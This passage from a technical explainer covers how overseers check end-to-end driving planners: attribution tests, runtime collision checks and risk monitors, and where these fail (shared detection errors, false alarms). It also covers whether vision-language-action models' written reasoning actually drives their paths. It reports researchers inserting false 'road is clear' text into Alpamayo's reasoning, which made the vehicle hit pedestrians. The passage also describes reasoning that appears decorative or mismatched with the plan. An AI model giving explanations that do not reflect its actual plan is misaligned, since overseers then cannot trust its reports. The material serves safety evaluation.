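CADET's scaling can also make a frame look worse than it is. CADET scores each object's influence relative to the most influential object in the same frame, so some object always scores 1, even if removing it moves the plan by only a centimetre. An auditor should read the flags together with the unscaled distances.

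When Guo and colleagues removed the flagged objects and planned again, the average distance from the human path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change to mean that the distance score can't detect reliance on the wrong objects, which fits the evidence that a network without cameras can do well on it. Some of the flagged objects may also have been useful. A stopped school bus across the road, or a warning sign before roadworks, can't hit the ego vehicle, but a careful driver slows for both. CADET's physical test measures only the chance of a collision with the object itself, not whether the object indicates a hazard ahead.

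### When the detector is wrong

Guo and colleagues call the physical test an external anchor because it follows from geometry and not from patterns in the training data. But the geometry comes from the planner's own detections, which it also learned to make from data.

If the detector misses the delivery van, the van has no query, so CADET can't remove it, measure its influence or report that the planner should have reacted to it. A phantom car in the lane has a high ρ, so if the ego vehicle brakes hard for it, the audit counts the braking as justified.

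CADET can flag a real obstacle when the detector gives it low confidence. Suppose the van with its ramp down blocks the lane completely, but its detection confidence is only 0.3. With a class weight of 1, ρ is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, which is too low to protect it. If the van has the most influence on the plan, its score is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, and CADET flags it as something the planner should not rely on. Guo and colleagues also propose a repair that removes flagged objects while the vehicle drives, which would delete the van from the planner's inputs.

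CADET can thus show whether a plan makes sense given what the planner detected. To judge the plan against the actual street, an auditor needs another source, such as a separate sensor or people, to identify which road users are relevant. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used five labellers per scene to review the validation set of Waymo's motion recordings, the part kept for testing models. They marked every road user who might have affected the human driver, and the researchers counted anyone marked by at least one labeller as relevant. On average, this was only 13% of the road users present. Deleting all the others should have made no difference to models that predict the ego vehicle's path, but it changed the models' errors by 25 to 38% of their original size, sometimes reducing them. Human judgement also has limits, since only one labeller marked 24% of the road users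 counted as relevant.

Roelofs and colleagues also point out a weakness in removing one object at a time. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one leaves the other, and the plan stays the same. Both would have an influence of zero in CADET, although the vehicle stopped because of them. Testing pairs solves this case, but 50 objects make 1,225 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly for larger groups.

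### Same forecast, same path, different causes

An invented example shows what changing a forecast can reveal that the forecast and the planned path alone do not. In a set of recordings, a telephone cabinet stands at the kerb just before a junction where traffic often queues. Whenever the cabinet is in view, the car ahead is braking, and the human driver brakes too. Of two planners trained on these recordings, one brakes at 3 metres per second squared when the car ahead slows, and the other brakes just as hard when it detects the cabinet.

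Both can be written as

braking = w₁ · car + w₂ · cabinet

where "car" is 1 if the car ahead is slowing and "cabinet" is 1 if the cabinet is present. One planner has weights of 3 and 0, the other 0 and 3. Any pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits the recordings perfectly.

Both planners use the same forecasting module, which correctly predicts that the car ahead will slow to a stop. Both planned paths end five metres behind that car. Each plan is consistent with the forecast, so an overseer who saw only these outputs would approve both.

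| Intervention | Braking for the car | Braking for the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the car's query | 0 | 3 |
| Remove the cabinet's query | 3 | 0 |
| Change the car's internal prediction so that it drives on | 0 | 3 |
| Remove both queries | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three changes to a single object distinguishes the two planners. CADET would flag the cabinet for the second planner and nothing for the first. The overseer learns nothing from removing both objects or from editing a displayed forecast that isn't an input to either plan.

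The test requires the detector to have a query for the cabinet. Many detectors have no class for street furniture, and the cabinet may influence the plan only through the general image or BEV features. Removing the car's query would still show that something else causes the braking. To identify the cause, the engineer would have to edit the camera image or rebuild the scene in a simulator.

A third planner might brake if either object is present. Removing only the car or only the cabinet would leave its braking at 3, as if it depended on neither. The overseer would have to show it each object without the other.

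### Aims that stay hidden

Even if the interventions show that a planner brakes for the car, they don't show what the braking is for. One planner's cost function might count harm to anyone in a collision, while another's counts only damage to the ego vehicle. A third planner might have no explicit cost function and simply reproduce what human drivers did. All three would stop behind a slowing car and drive on if the car were removed.

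An overseer who can see the forecast can rule out some explanations of a planner's choice. In P3, a probability of 0.2 with a weight of 10 gives the same cost as 0.4 with a weight of 5, and the forecast distinguishes the two cases. The overseer still doesn't know the weight, because different weights can produce the same path from the same forecast. In the earlier example of waiting behind the cyclist or pulling out, the vehicle waits whether the weight is 9 or 900. The refitted versions of QuAD showed how much a hidden difference in weights can matter in other scenes.

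More examples of behaviour don't necessarily settle the question. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Even with many comparisons, the learned reward could depend on the wrong features. Some researchers use an agent's path to infer its beliefs and desires separately. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which is not about driving, editing the inferred belief lowered the probability of the agent's goal by only about 0.02 when a quarter of the path was visible, and the effect shrank as more of the path was shown.

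Further interventions can distinguish between some of the aims a planner might have. An engineer could replace the car with a cyclist and see whether the ego vehicle leaves more room, or build a scene in which the only way to avoid a person is to scrape a wall. A planner that counts only damage to its own vehicle might then act differently from one that counts all harm. Each test helps only if the competing aims lead to different plans in that scene. For example, if a planner brakes for cars except when it is running late, tests in which it is on time won't reveal the exception.

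An effect of lateness on the plan is easier to find in a planner with an explicit cost function, because an engineer can read the weights and look for a term that depends on lateness. In a planner without one, the effect could be spread across millions of parameters, and the occupancy forecast would look the same whether or not the vehicle was late.

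## Checking plans against forecasts while driving

To intervene on a prediction, an engineer has to rerun the planner in a laboratory with something changed. A runtime check is simpler and can be done while the vehicle is driving. Software compares each planned path with the forecast positions of other road users, and if the two conflict, it can adjust the path, brake or hand control to another program. The check tests whether the plan agrees with another description of the scene, and does not require an explanation of why the planner chose the path.

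### UniAD's correction step

UniAD's correction step combines a runtime check with a repair. It takes the network's six planned positions and searches for six new ones with a lower cost:

cost = a · (distance from the original path) + b · Σₜ Σ G(distance from point t to an occupied cell)

The inner sum covers the cells within five metres of point t that are forecast to be occupied at time t. G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a spread of one metre, so an occupied cell at the point adds a lot to the cost, and one three metres away adds almost nothing. Hu and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 5.

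A solver starts from the network's path and lowers its cost step by step, using the slope and curvature of the cost (Newton's method). *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that most algorithms for this kind of problem need a starting path. The cost can have several low points, and the solver tends to settle in one near the starting path, even if a safer path exists further away.

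### Simulated near-crashes

The correction reduced collisions in UniAD's original tests, but those used ordinary recorded drives, in which few plans hit anything. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested it in scenarios where a crash was imminent. For each of 14 drives from nuScenes, they trained a neural renderer, a network that learns a street from camera images and can draw it from new positions. They removed the moving vehicles and put one back so that the ego vehicle, if it kept its speed and steering, would hit it in about four seconds. The other vehicle stood still in the lane, came head-on, or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

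VAD has no occupancy forecast, so the researchers drew its predicted road users onto a grid to give it the same correction. For comparison, they also built a simple driver that keeps a constant speed and brakes if UniAD or VAD has detected an object in a corridor ahead. The corridor extends two metres to each side and as far forward as the vehicle travels in two seconds. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

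| | All | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking on UniAD's detections | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking on VAD's detections | 68.7% | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

Without correction, UniAD drove into a stationary vehicle in nearly nine runs out of ten. The simple driver, using UniAD's own detections, hit it in fewer than one in ten. UniAD had usually detected the vehicle, with a detection rate of 97% at a distance of 5 to 15 metres. A person watching the display would have seen the vehicle in the right place and a planned path running through it.

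Poor rendering is an unlikely explanation, since UniAD's detection score was almost the same on rendered images as on real ones (0.489 and 0.490). Ljungbergh and colleagues blame the planner's training data, which contain no situations like these. VAD is trained with losses that reward plans for agreeing with its detections and predictions, but that agreement did not carry over to the near-crashes.

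The simple driver's perfect failure rate in the other scenarios is less damning than it looks. The researchers designed the head-on scenarios so that a driver has to steer to avoid the crash, and a crossing vehicle enters the corridor too late. Their overall score gives some credit for braking:

score = 5 if there is no collision, otherwise 4 · (1 − impact speed / impact speed with no reaction)

A crash at half the original impact speed therefore scores 2. Braking on UniAD's detections scored 2.65 by this measure and the corrected UniAD scored only 1.84, although their collision rates were nearly equal.

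Correction helped VAD more than UniAD. That may be partly because the grids drawn for VAD treated all of a road user's predicted paths as equally likely, which probably exaggerated the occupied area. Exaggeration helps in a test where every scenario contains a real threat, but on an ordinary street it could make the vehicle swerve unnecessarily.

In *CriticalScenes* (2026), extra training on generated near-crash scenes reduced UniAD's path error in such scenes from 16.77 to 1.99 metres at three seconds, but its collision rate in NeuroNCAP only fell from 66.7% to 65.2%, and head-on collisions increased. Among the newer planners compared in *ImagiDrive* (2025), the best still collided in 44.9% of runs. Collision rates from different papers should be compared with care, because *ImagiDrive* lists 93.9% for SparseDrive and *CriticalScenes* lists 52.7%.

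### How a correction can cause a crash

UniAD's cost treats each planned point separately. An invented example in one dimension shows what can go wrong. The ego vehicle plans to drive straight on at 10 metres per second, so its planned points are 5 metres apart. A parked car blocks the lane from 10.5 to 14.5 metres ahead and fills four one-metre cells. With UniAD's settings, and the squared distance as the first term of the cost, the correction gives these positions:

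| Time | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original point | 5.0 m | 10.0 m | 15.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Corrected point | 5.0 m | 9.4 m | 15.6 m | 20.0 m |
| Speed since the previous point | 10.0 m/s | 8.9 m/s | 12.2 m/s | 8.9 m/s |

One point, just before the parked car, moves back, and another, just beyond it, moves forward. Both points are now further from occupied cells, so the cost is lower. To follow them, the vehicle would have to slow slightly and then accelerate through the parked car.

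Ljungbergh and colleagues saw this happen in some of their runs. The correction pushed some points to the wrong side of the other vehicle, and the ego vehicle steered into it and sped up just before impact. In other runs, the correction moved the path in the right direction but not far enough, and the vehicles scraped each other. The cost function measures distances from a point, so it barely accounts for the ego vehicle's length and width. In the example, a car four metres long centred at 9.4 metres would already overlap the parked one.

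*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) found the same trait in ordinary turns. Its benchmark contains 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets. UniAD's network produces a smooth path, but the correction then moves single points by more than a metre, which leaves kinks. The correction also ignores the drivable area that UniAD maps. Moves of more than a metre took the path off that area in 4.6% of cases and brought it back in 0.6%. This fits the earlier finding that the correction makes UniAD hit the road's edge more often. However, the kinks were as common in successful turns as in failed ones, so they don't explain why UniAD fails so many.

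A cost that penalised sudden changes of speed would make the path smoother, but the path could still run through the parked car. To detect that, the software has to test the vehicle's whole outline along the whole path. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a system that refines the plans of VAD, UniAD and other models with a cost for coming close to road users and a strict test for overlapping boxes. When the researchers removed the test but kept the cost, collisions rose from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. The test therefore seems to catch some paths that the cost allows, though the numbers are small.

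### Monitors that estimate the risk of a plan

A check can also raise an alarm without changing the path. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared several ways to do this for UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and GenAD, another end-to-end planner. They called a plan risky if it would bring the ego vehicle within one metre of a recorded road user during the next three seconds. They judged UniAD's plans before the correction step.

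The simplest monitor is a rule that moves each box the planner has detected along its most likely predicted path and adds up any overlap with the ego vehicle's outline and its one-metre margin. An overseer could apply the same rule to a log of the planner's readable outputs.

The other two monitors are small networks, both called RiskMonitor. RiskMonitor-T takes as input the planner's internal vectors for the plan and for each road user. RiskMonitor-G takes the same vectors plus the readable predictions, expressed as each road user's position relative to the planned path. Both learn from recordings with known outcomes, and the planner does not change.

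Each monitor gives every plan a score, and the researchers compared the scores using two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen risky plan scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. For average precision, the researchers ranked the plans from highest score to lowest, calculated the share of risky plans from the top of the list down to each risky plan, and averaged those shares. Guessing gives an average precision of roughly the share of risky plans in the whole set.

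Suppose a monitor ranks five plans in the order risky, safe, safe, risky, safe. Of the six possible pairs of a risky and a safe plan, four are in the right order, so AUROC is 67%. Counting from the top of the ranking, the share of risky plans is 1/1 at the first risky plan and 2/4 at the second, so average precision, the mean of these two shares, is 75%.

On UniAD's plans, the overlap rule had an AUROC of 78.6% and an average precision of 36.6%. RiskMonitor-T did about as well, with 82.4% and 36.0%. RiskMonitor-G did clearly better, with 90.3% and 61.8%. The pattern was similar for the other planners, although the gain in average precision over the rule was too small to be certain for SparseDrive.

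These results are encouraging for readable outputs. On all four planners, a simple rule that anyone can inspect matched the average precision of a network trained on the planner's internal vectors. Adding the readable predictions to those vectors improved the network on all four. A common test of uncertainty, which measures how much the plan varies when parts of the planner are switched off at random, had an average precision of only 11.6% on UniAD.

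### False alarms in 10,000 plans

In the recordings, 8.09% of UniAD's plans were risky. In 10,000 plans, that makes 809 risky ones and 9,191 safe ones.

When the overlap rule catches half of the risky plans, or about 405, 57.85% of its alarms are correct. It therefore raises 404.5 / 0.5785 ≈ 699 alarms, of which about 295 are false. When it catches 70%, or about 566, only 19.27% of its alarms are correct, so it raises about 2,940 alarms, of which about 2,370 are false. Catching the additional 162 risky plans adds nearly 2,100 false alarms, or about 13 per plan.

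| False alarms in 10,000 plans | To catch 50% | To catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule | 295 | 2,370 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 800 | 1,800 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 240 | 955 |

The jump comes from the way the rule scores plans. A plan scores above zero only if a predicted road user overlaps its path, and across the four planners just 45 to 61% of risky plans did so. In the rest, the planner had missed the road user or wrongly predicted where it would go, so these plans score exactly zero, like thousands of safe ones. The rule cannot rank plans with the same score, so to catch more risky plans it has to pick at random among those that score zero.

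The second figure for the rule is rough. Its precision at that point has a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 64%, because the result depends on exactly where the overlaps run out.

A monitor's alarms would also be wrong more often on ordinary roads if risky plans were rarer there. If only 8 plans in 10,000 were risky, and the rule still caught half of them and flagged 3.2% of safe plans, it would raise 4 correct alarms and about 320 false ones.

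Xiong and colleagues also counted alarms as a passenger might notice them, treating a run of consecutive alarms as one event. With one false event every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught between 34% and 54% of risky episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught between 71% and 84%. Their test recordings last only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure the low rates a production vehicle would need, such as one false alarm an hour.

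### Braking on an alarm

The researchers then connected each monitor to UniAD in NeuroNCAP, with UniAD's own correction switched on. At the first alarm, the vehicle braked to a stop and stayed there. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| | All | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 63.9% | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% |
| Overlap rule | 33.3% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
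| RiskMonitor-T | 26.5% | 6.0% | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 23.7% | 0.6% | 55.6% | 14.8% |

(The starting rate is a few points below the 68.7% that Ljungbergh and colleagues reported because Xiong and colleagues ran the scenarios again.)

Even the overlap rule almost halved the collision rate. UniAD's outputs therefore contained enough information to prevent many of these crashes, but its planner had not used it. The fall in head-on collisions is surprising, since braking alone was not supposed to prevent them. The other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does, so an ego vehicle that brakes early may stop short of the point where they would have collided.

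Every scenario in this test contains a real threat, and needless stops do not affect the score. In the scenes used to set the braking thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6% and 20% of safe plans at those thresholds. With two plans a second, even a 6% rate would produce a false alarm about every eight seconds on average. Xiong and colleagues call the braking a proof of concept and do not claim it is ready for the road.

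### The bus that planner and monitor both missed

In one of the failed runs, UniAD did not detect a bus directly ahead of the ego vehicle. RiskMonitor-T reads UniAD's internal vectors for detected road users, and none of those described the bus. The monitor predicted no collision, and the ego vehicle crashed a few steps later.

An undetected object was involved in 10.6% of UniAD's risky plans in the nuScenes recordings, and in up to 20.7% for the other planners. With false alarms on 10% of safe plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's risky plans involving an object the planner had detected, but only 17.5% of those involving an undetected object. The correction step also misses undetected objects, since UniAD forecasts occupancy only for road users it is tracking.

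Missed detections affected RiskMonitor-G less with VAD and SparseDrive than with UniAD. For these two planners, it caught about three quarters of the risky plans that involved undetected objects, the same share as when the planner had detected the object. Both planners pass on vectors for many possible objects, including doubtful ones, whereas UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks. Some of the vectors from VAD and SparseDrive apparently contained information about objects the detector had rejected.

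The figures for UniAD also leave out some of the hardest cases. Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 frames because UniAD tracked no vehicles in them, so the monitors had no input. Most of those frames may well have shown empty streets, but a frame with one undetected bus and no other vehicles would have been excluded too. In the braking test, a frame like that could not trigger either version of RiskMonitor.

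### Argus: a monitor with its own view of the scene

A monitor can avoid some of these shared errors by analyzing the scene independently of the planner. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, which can also take over the driving. The researchers attached it to UniAD, VAD and TCP. TCP is an end-to-end planner with no BEV display.

Argus uses a separate network, BEVFormer, to turn the camera images into a list of objects seen from above, with their positions, speeds, headings and sizes. It does not use the planner's predictions. It calculates where each vehicle will be over the next three seconds with a simple physical model, from the vehicle's speed, acceleration and steering. It assumes that pedestrians keep their current speed and heading. For the ego vehicle, it uses the same physical model with the acceleration and steering needed to follow the planned path.

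Small errors in speed or steering grow over three seconds, so Argus gradually enlarges the boxes over that period. By the end, the ego vehicle's box is 130% of its original size and other vehicles' boxes are 200% of theirs. Argus records a collision hazard if two boxes overlap and the predicted moment of impact is no later than it was in the previous frame. If the planner is already steering away or braking, the predicted impact usually moves later, and Argus then records no hazard.

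Argus stores the most recent results in a short list, called a buffer, and takes over when enough of them are alarms, so a single alarm doesn't trigger a takeover. For UniAD, the buffer holds five results and the threshold is four. Separate buffers cover stop signals and stalling. After a takeover, a rule-based driver steers around fixed obstacles and adjusts its speed to whatever is in front, until 20 results in a row show no hazard.

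These settings trade missed hazards against false alarms. On ten test routes with UniAD, acting on every alarm caught all the hazards, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. With a buffer of ten and a threshold of eight, 60% were necessary, but Argus missed half the hazards. It missed a third of the hazards without enlarged boxes and none with much larger boxes, but the much larger boxes made more than half of its takeovers unnecessary, and the driving score fell from 83.6 to 63.9.

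Argus reduced violations by an average of 64.38% over 240 simulated routes. The average covers collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on each of two benchmarks. Collisions per kilometre fell by 51% on one benchmark and 66% on the other, and stalls fell by more than 75% on both. Argus caught 94% of the hazards, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary.

### How much perfect scene data would help

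The researchers repeated the tests with privileged data, meaning the simulator gave Argus the true position and speed of every object. This shows how much of the remaining risk came from errors in Argus's own view of the scene. The results for UniAD on Bench2Drive were as follows.

| | UniAD alone | With Argus, cameras | With Argus, privileged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 44.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
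| Collisions per km | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| Missed stop signals per km | 1.51 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stalls per km | 2.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Perfect data eliminated missed stop signals but removed only about a fifth of the remaining collisions. The rest must have other causes. The physical model can't predict that a car will turn or a pedestrian will step out, the takeover may come too late, and other road users may hit the ego vehicle whatever it does.

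Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that Argus keeps the vehicle safe, but it assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of how vehicles move. The 3.90 collisions per kilometre occurred with accurate perception, so the motion model is evidently wrong often enough to cause collisions.

The monitor was also much faster with perfect, privileged data, taking about 4 milliseconds per evaluation compared with about 365 milliseconds with cameras. Almost all of the camera-based time was spent building the bird's-eye view. Argus runs alongside the planner, so it does not slow the planner down. But if a vehicle had to wait for four camera-based evaluations in a row before a takeover, the wait would be almost 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would travel nearly 15 metres in that time.

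### Where a check gets its information

UniAD's correction, the overlap rule and RiskMonitor-G all reuse the planner's own predictions, so they take little extra compute. They also test whether the plan agrees with the predictions on a display, as an overseer would want to. But if the prediction is wrong, the check is wrong in the same way. If the planner predicts that the cyclist will stop behind the delivery van and plans to drive past, the overlap rule finds no conflict, even when the cyclist is about to swing out.

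The simple driver in NeuroNCAP reuses only the planner's detections. It would brake for the cyclist as soon as the cyclist entered its corridor, whatever the planner had predicted, but it can't react to a bus that the planner hasn't detected.

Argus makes its own detections, but from the same cameras. UniAD's encoder is also a BEVFormer, and Hu and colleagues started its training from BEVFormer's published weights. If glare or an unusual shape hides the bus from UniAD, it may well hide it from Argus. The chance that both miss it is

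P(both miss) = P(planner misses) · P(monitor misses, given that the planner has missed)

Suppose the planner and the monitor each miss 2% of buses. If their errors were unrelated, 4 buses in 10,000 would be missed by both. If the monitor missed half of the buses that the planner missed, that number would be 100. A manufacturer who tested the two separately would find a 2% error rate for each in either case, so the tests have to measure how often both miss the same bus.

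A monitor with its own lidar or radar should share fewer errors with a planner that uses cameras, because glare affects those sensors differently. The tests of NeuroNCAP, RiskMonitor and Argus used only cameras, so they don't show how much a separate sensor would help. The runs with privileged data from the simulator give an idea of the upper limit for Argus, since that data can't share the planner's errors.

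The available evidence suggests that the form of the data matters less than whether the van is detected at all. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) used different descriptions of the scene to filter out unsafe candidate paths. With perfect boxes, 1.50% of the chosen paths still led to a collision at three seconds, compared with 1.30% with perfect occupancy.

### Worst-case distance rules

All these checks depend on a prediction of what other road users will do. Some engineers prefer to keep enough distance for the worst behaviour that they consider reasonable. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. For a vehicle following another, the minimum gap is

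gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following vehicle and u that of the one ahead. The rule assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible, at B, while the follower keeps accelerating at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes only moderately, at b. If both drive at 10 metres per second, with ρ at half a second, a at 2, b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 14 metres. MP3's cost for following distance is based on similar reasoning.

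An auditor can verify such a rule with a few measurements and no forecast. The rule protects only if the assumed limits hold, and cautious limits require large gaps that other drivers will fill. It applies only to vehicles the car has detected, so it too fails if the car does not detect a bus.

*FloCOS* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It predicts a compact region that each surrounding vehicle may occupy at each future moment, and its planner must keep a minimum distance from every region. This is a hard constraint, so the planner cannot enter a region in exchange for some other benefit. UniAD's correction, by contrast, can accept some overlap to stay close to the original path. But a learned model predicts FloCOS's regions, so the constraint does not protect against a vehicle that leaves its predicted region.

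### What an overseer can conclude from a passed check

A plan that passes a check stays clear of everything in the check's data, by the margins the engineers chose, until the forecast ends. The data may still be wrong, as in the bus example.

Passing the check also does not show that the planner took other road users into account. In open-loop tests, a perfect overlap check would have passed nearly all the plans of Ego-MLP, which uses no camera input, because most plans on most streets would not hit anything. Results from near-crashes are more informative because a planner that ignores traffic fails there.

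Passing the check is even weaker evidence of a good planner when the path has already been corrected. UniAD uses the forecast to correct the path, so the two will usually agree afterwards, even if the network's original path ran through another car. To judge the planner, an overseer needs a log of the path before correction as well as the one the vehicle followed.

After a crash, a check's record can help narrow down the cause. If the check raised an alarm and the vehicle drove on, investigators can look at the alarm threshold and the braking. If the plan passed and the data show nothing at the point of impact, the likely fault is in the detection or the forecast. If the plan passed even though the data show the other vehicle there, the check itself may be at fault, for example because it tested points and ignored the car's outline.

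## Written explanations and predicted images compared with structured outputs

A runtime check on an occupancy forecast compares one set of positions with another. But some vision-language-action (VLA) models give an overseer only a sentence and a path. If the sentence reads "slow down for the cyclist ahead", a person or another program has to decide whether the path's coordinates amount to slowing down for a cyclist. Researchers have begun to measure how well that works. As with grids, they ask whether the text is true, whether the plan depends on it, and whether the plan agrees with it.

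### Alpamayo's explanations and its paths

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations, each paired with a planned path, from Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA model from NVIDIA. The model writes a short explanation and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it in a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recorded drives. They chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre, so the rates below don't apply to ordinary driving.

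They first judged each explanation without looking at the path. They counted an explanation as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a sensible reason for it. A third of the explanations, 50 in all, were unreliable. Of these, 43 described the scene incorrectly, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent. Some failed in two ways.

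| Manoeuvre in the explanation | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Looking for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |
| Speeding up to overtake | 3 of 10 |

(An explanation can count in more than one row.) On the street with the delivery van, the ego vehicle has to wait for the oncoming car or find a gap and pull out. Alpamayo's explanations were least reliable for these manoeuvres.

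The researchers then compared the 100 reliable explanations with the paths the model planned. In 26 cases, the path did not match the manoeuvre described in the explanation. So the model wrote a reliable explanation and planned a path that matched it in 74 of the original 150 cases, or about half.

### Checking text with the help of a map

Yu and colleagues built three automatic monitors to find the 26 inconsistent pairs. The simplest uses a dictionary to look up phrases in the explanation, converts the path into a list of actions and compares the two. Its F1 score was 0.38. The second gives the explanation and the path's coordinates to another AI model, which acts as a judge. With four judges tested, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.62.

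Many of the second monitor's errors came from bends in the road. In one case, the lane curved to the right, and the vehicle moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. This matched the explanation, "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the judge called it a contradiction because the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading.

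The third monitor adds the path's distance from the lane centre at each moment, which raised F1 to between 0.65 and 0.82. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, inconsistent pairs found rose from 18 to 21, and false alarms fell from 15 to 4. A much smaller judge with the lane data did better than Opus without it.

The researchers made the text easier to check by tying it to structured lane data from the simulator's detailed map, which Alpamayo had not produced. A vehicle without such a map could use its own predicted BEV map, but a misplaced lane in that prediction would make a good path look inconsistent.

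Lane data does not help verify claims about other road users. One explanation was that the ego vehicle should keep its distance from a slow vehicle ahead. The planned speed rose slightly, from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second, and a judge flagged the plan. The human annotators, who could see the video, considered it consistent and safe. The monitor had no measurement of the gap between the two vehicles, which an object list or motion prediction would have supplied.

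Inconsistency was also a sign of danger. Seven of the nine unsafe paths in this group did not match their explanations, and the third monitor flagged all seven with every judge. The other two matched, so a consistency check cannot be expected to catch them. Another eight unsafe paths came with unreliable explanations, which the researchers had already excluded by hand. A monitor in a vehicle would have to exclude such explanations automatically.

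The better judges were also slow. Alpamayo replans ten times a second, but one large judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds with the lane data. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels more than 37 metres in that time. A judge that returns probabilities instead of writing text took about 0.1 seconds, but 22 of its 45 alarms were false. Requiring two alarms in a row raised one small judge's precision from 0.58 to 0.88, but lowered the share of inconsistent pairs it found from 88% to 60%.

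### Replacing the explanation to see whether the path changes

A path can match its explanation even if the explanation did not influence it, because both may come from the same camera images. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested for this influence by replacing the text inside three VLA models and recomputing the path with everything else unchanged. When they put each model's own text through the same procedure as a control, the path did not change, so the procedure itself had no effect.

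ORION, a model that learned to drive in the same simulator, initially seemed the most faithful because its stated action was compatible with its path in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Further tests showed that its plan did depend on the text, though apparently not on the text's meaning. The researchers took an explanation that had once accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path more, by 0.85 metres on average.

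Alpamayo 1.5 responded as a reader would expect. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the next two seconds of its path by 0.39 metres, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened them by 0.08 metres. The small reductions added up as the vehicle drove on, and after 5.9 seconds with the false car in its explanation, it had covered 20.1 metres less than it did without that text.

This responsiveness can be dangerous. The researchers placed real obstacles on the road and kept inserting false statements that the road was clear and the vehicle should accelerate. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Without the false statements, it had stopped for all of these obstacles.

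These effects may be smaller on real roads. Alpamayo was trained on real images, so the unfamiliar simulator images may have made it rely more on the text. In the empty-road test, the effects were three to five times weaker for an earlier version, Alpamayo R1. The later version had extra training to make its paths follow its reasoning, which may explain the difference.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found a different result for two driving VLA models. Removing the written reasoning, while keeping the images and the vehicle's past motion, left their paths nearly unchanged. The study calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". Given this and the ORION result, an overseer can't assume that text affects a plan just because the model writes the text first, so each model needs its own test. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*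 describes a sensible way to measure the effect of editing the reasoning, by comparing the model's new path with the one it plans from its unedited reasoning. The distance from a human driver's path would mix the effect of the edit with the model's ordinary errors.

Even where the text does affect the path, the two may be inconsistent, as in Alpamayo 1.5's mismatched pairs. The model's path decoder also uses the camera images, which can outweigh the text.

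### Explanations written from a bird's-eye view

Some systems give a language model a bird's-eye view in place of camera images. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has run on a research vehicle without steering it. The system builds a bird's-eye-view grid with cells about two metres across, groups the cells into 324 patches and passes these to a small language model. The system then uses a single internal vector to produce both the planned path and a set of icons, such as "following" or "yielding". The language model also writes an explanation of about ten word fragments.

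A reviewer compared 200 of GridDriver's explanations with the camera images and found 80% fully correct. However, GridDriver was trained on sentences generated by fixed rules, which assigned a likely cause to each movement based on the labelled road users, the map and the vehicle's recorded motion. The model may have learned to give plausible reasons that are unrelated to its plan. In one scene, the vehicle slowed near a dead end at a construction site, and GridDriver's explanation cited a moving vehicle, although the surrounding cars were parked.

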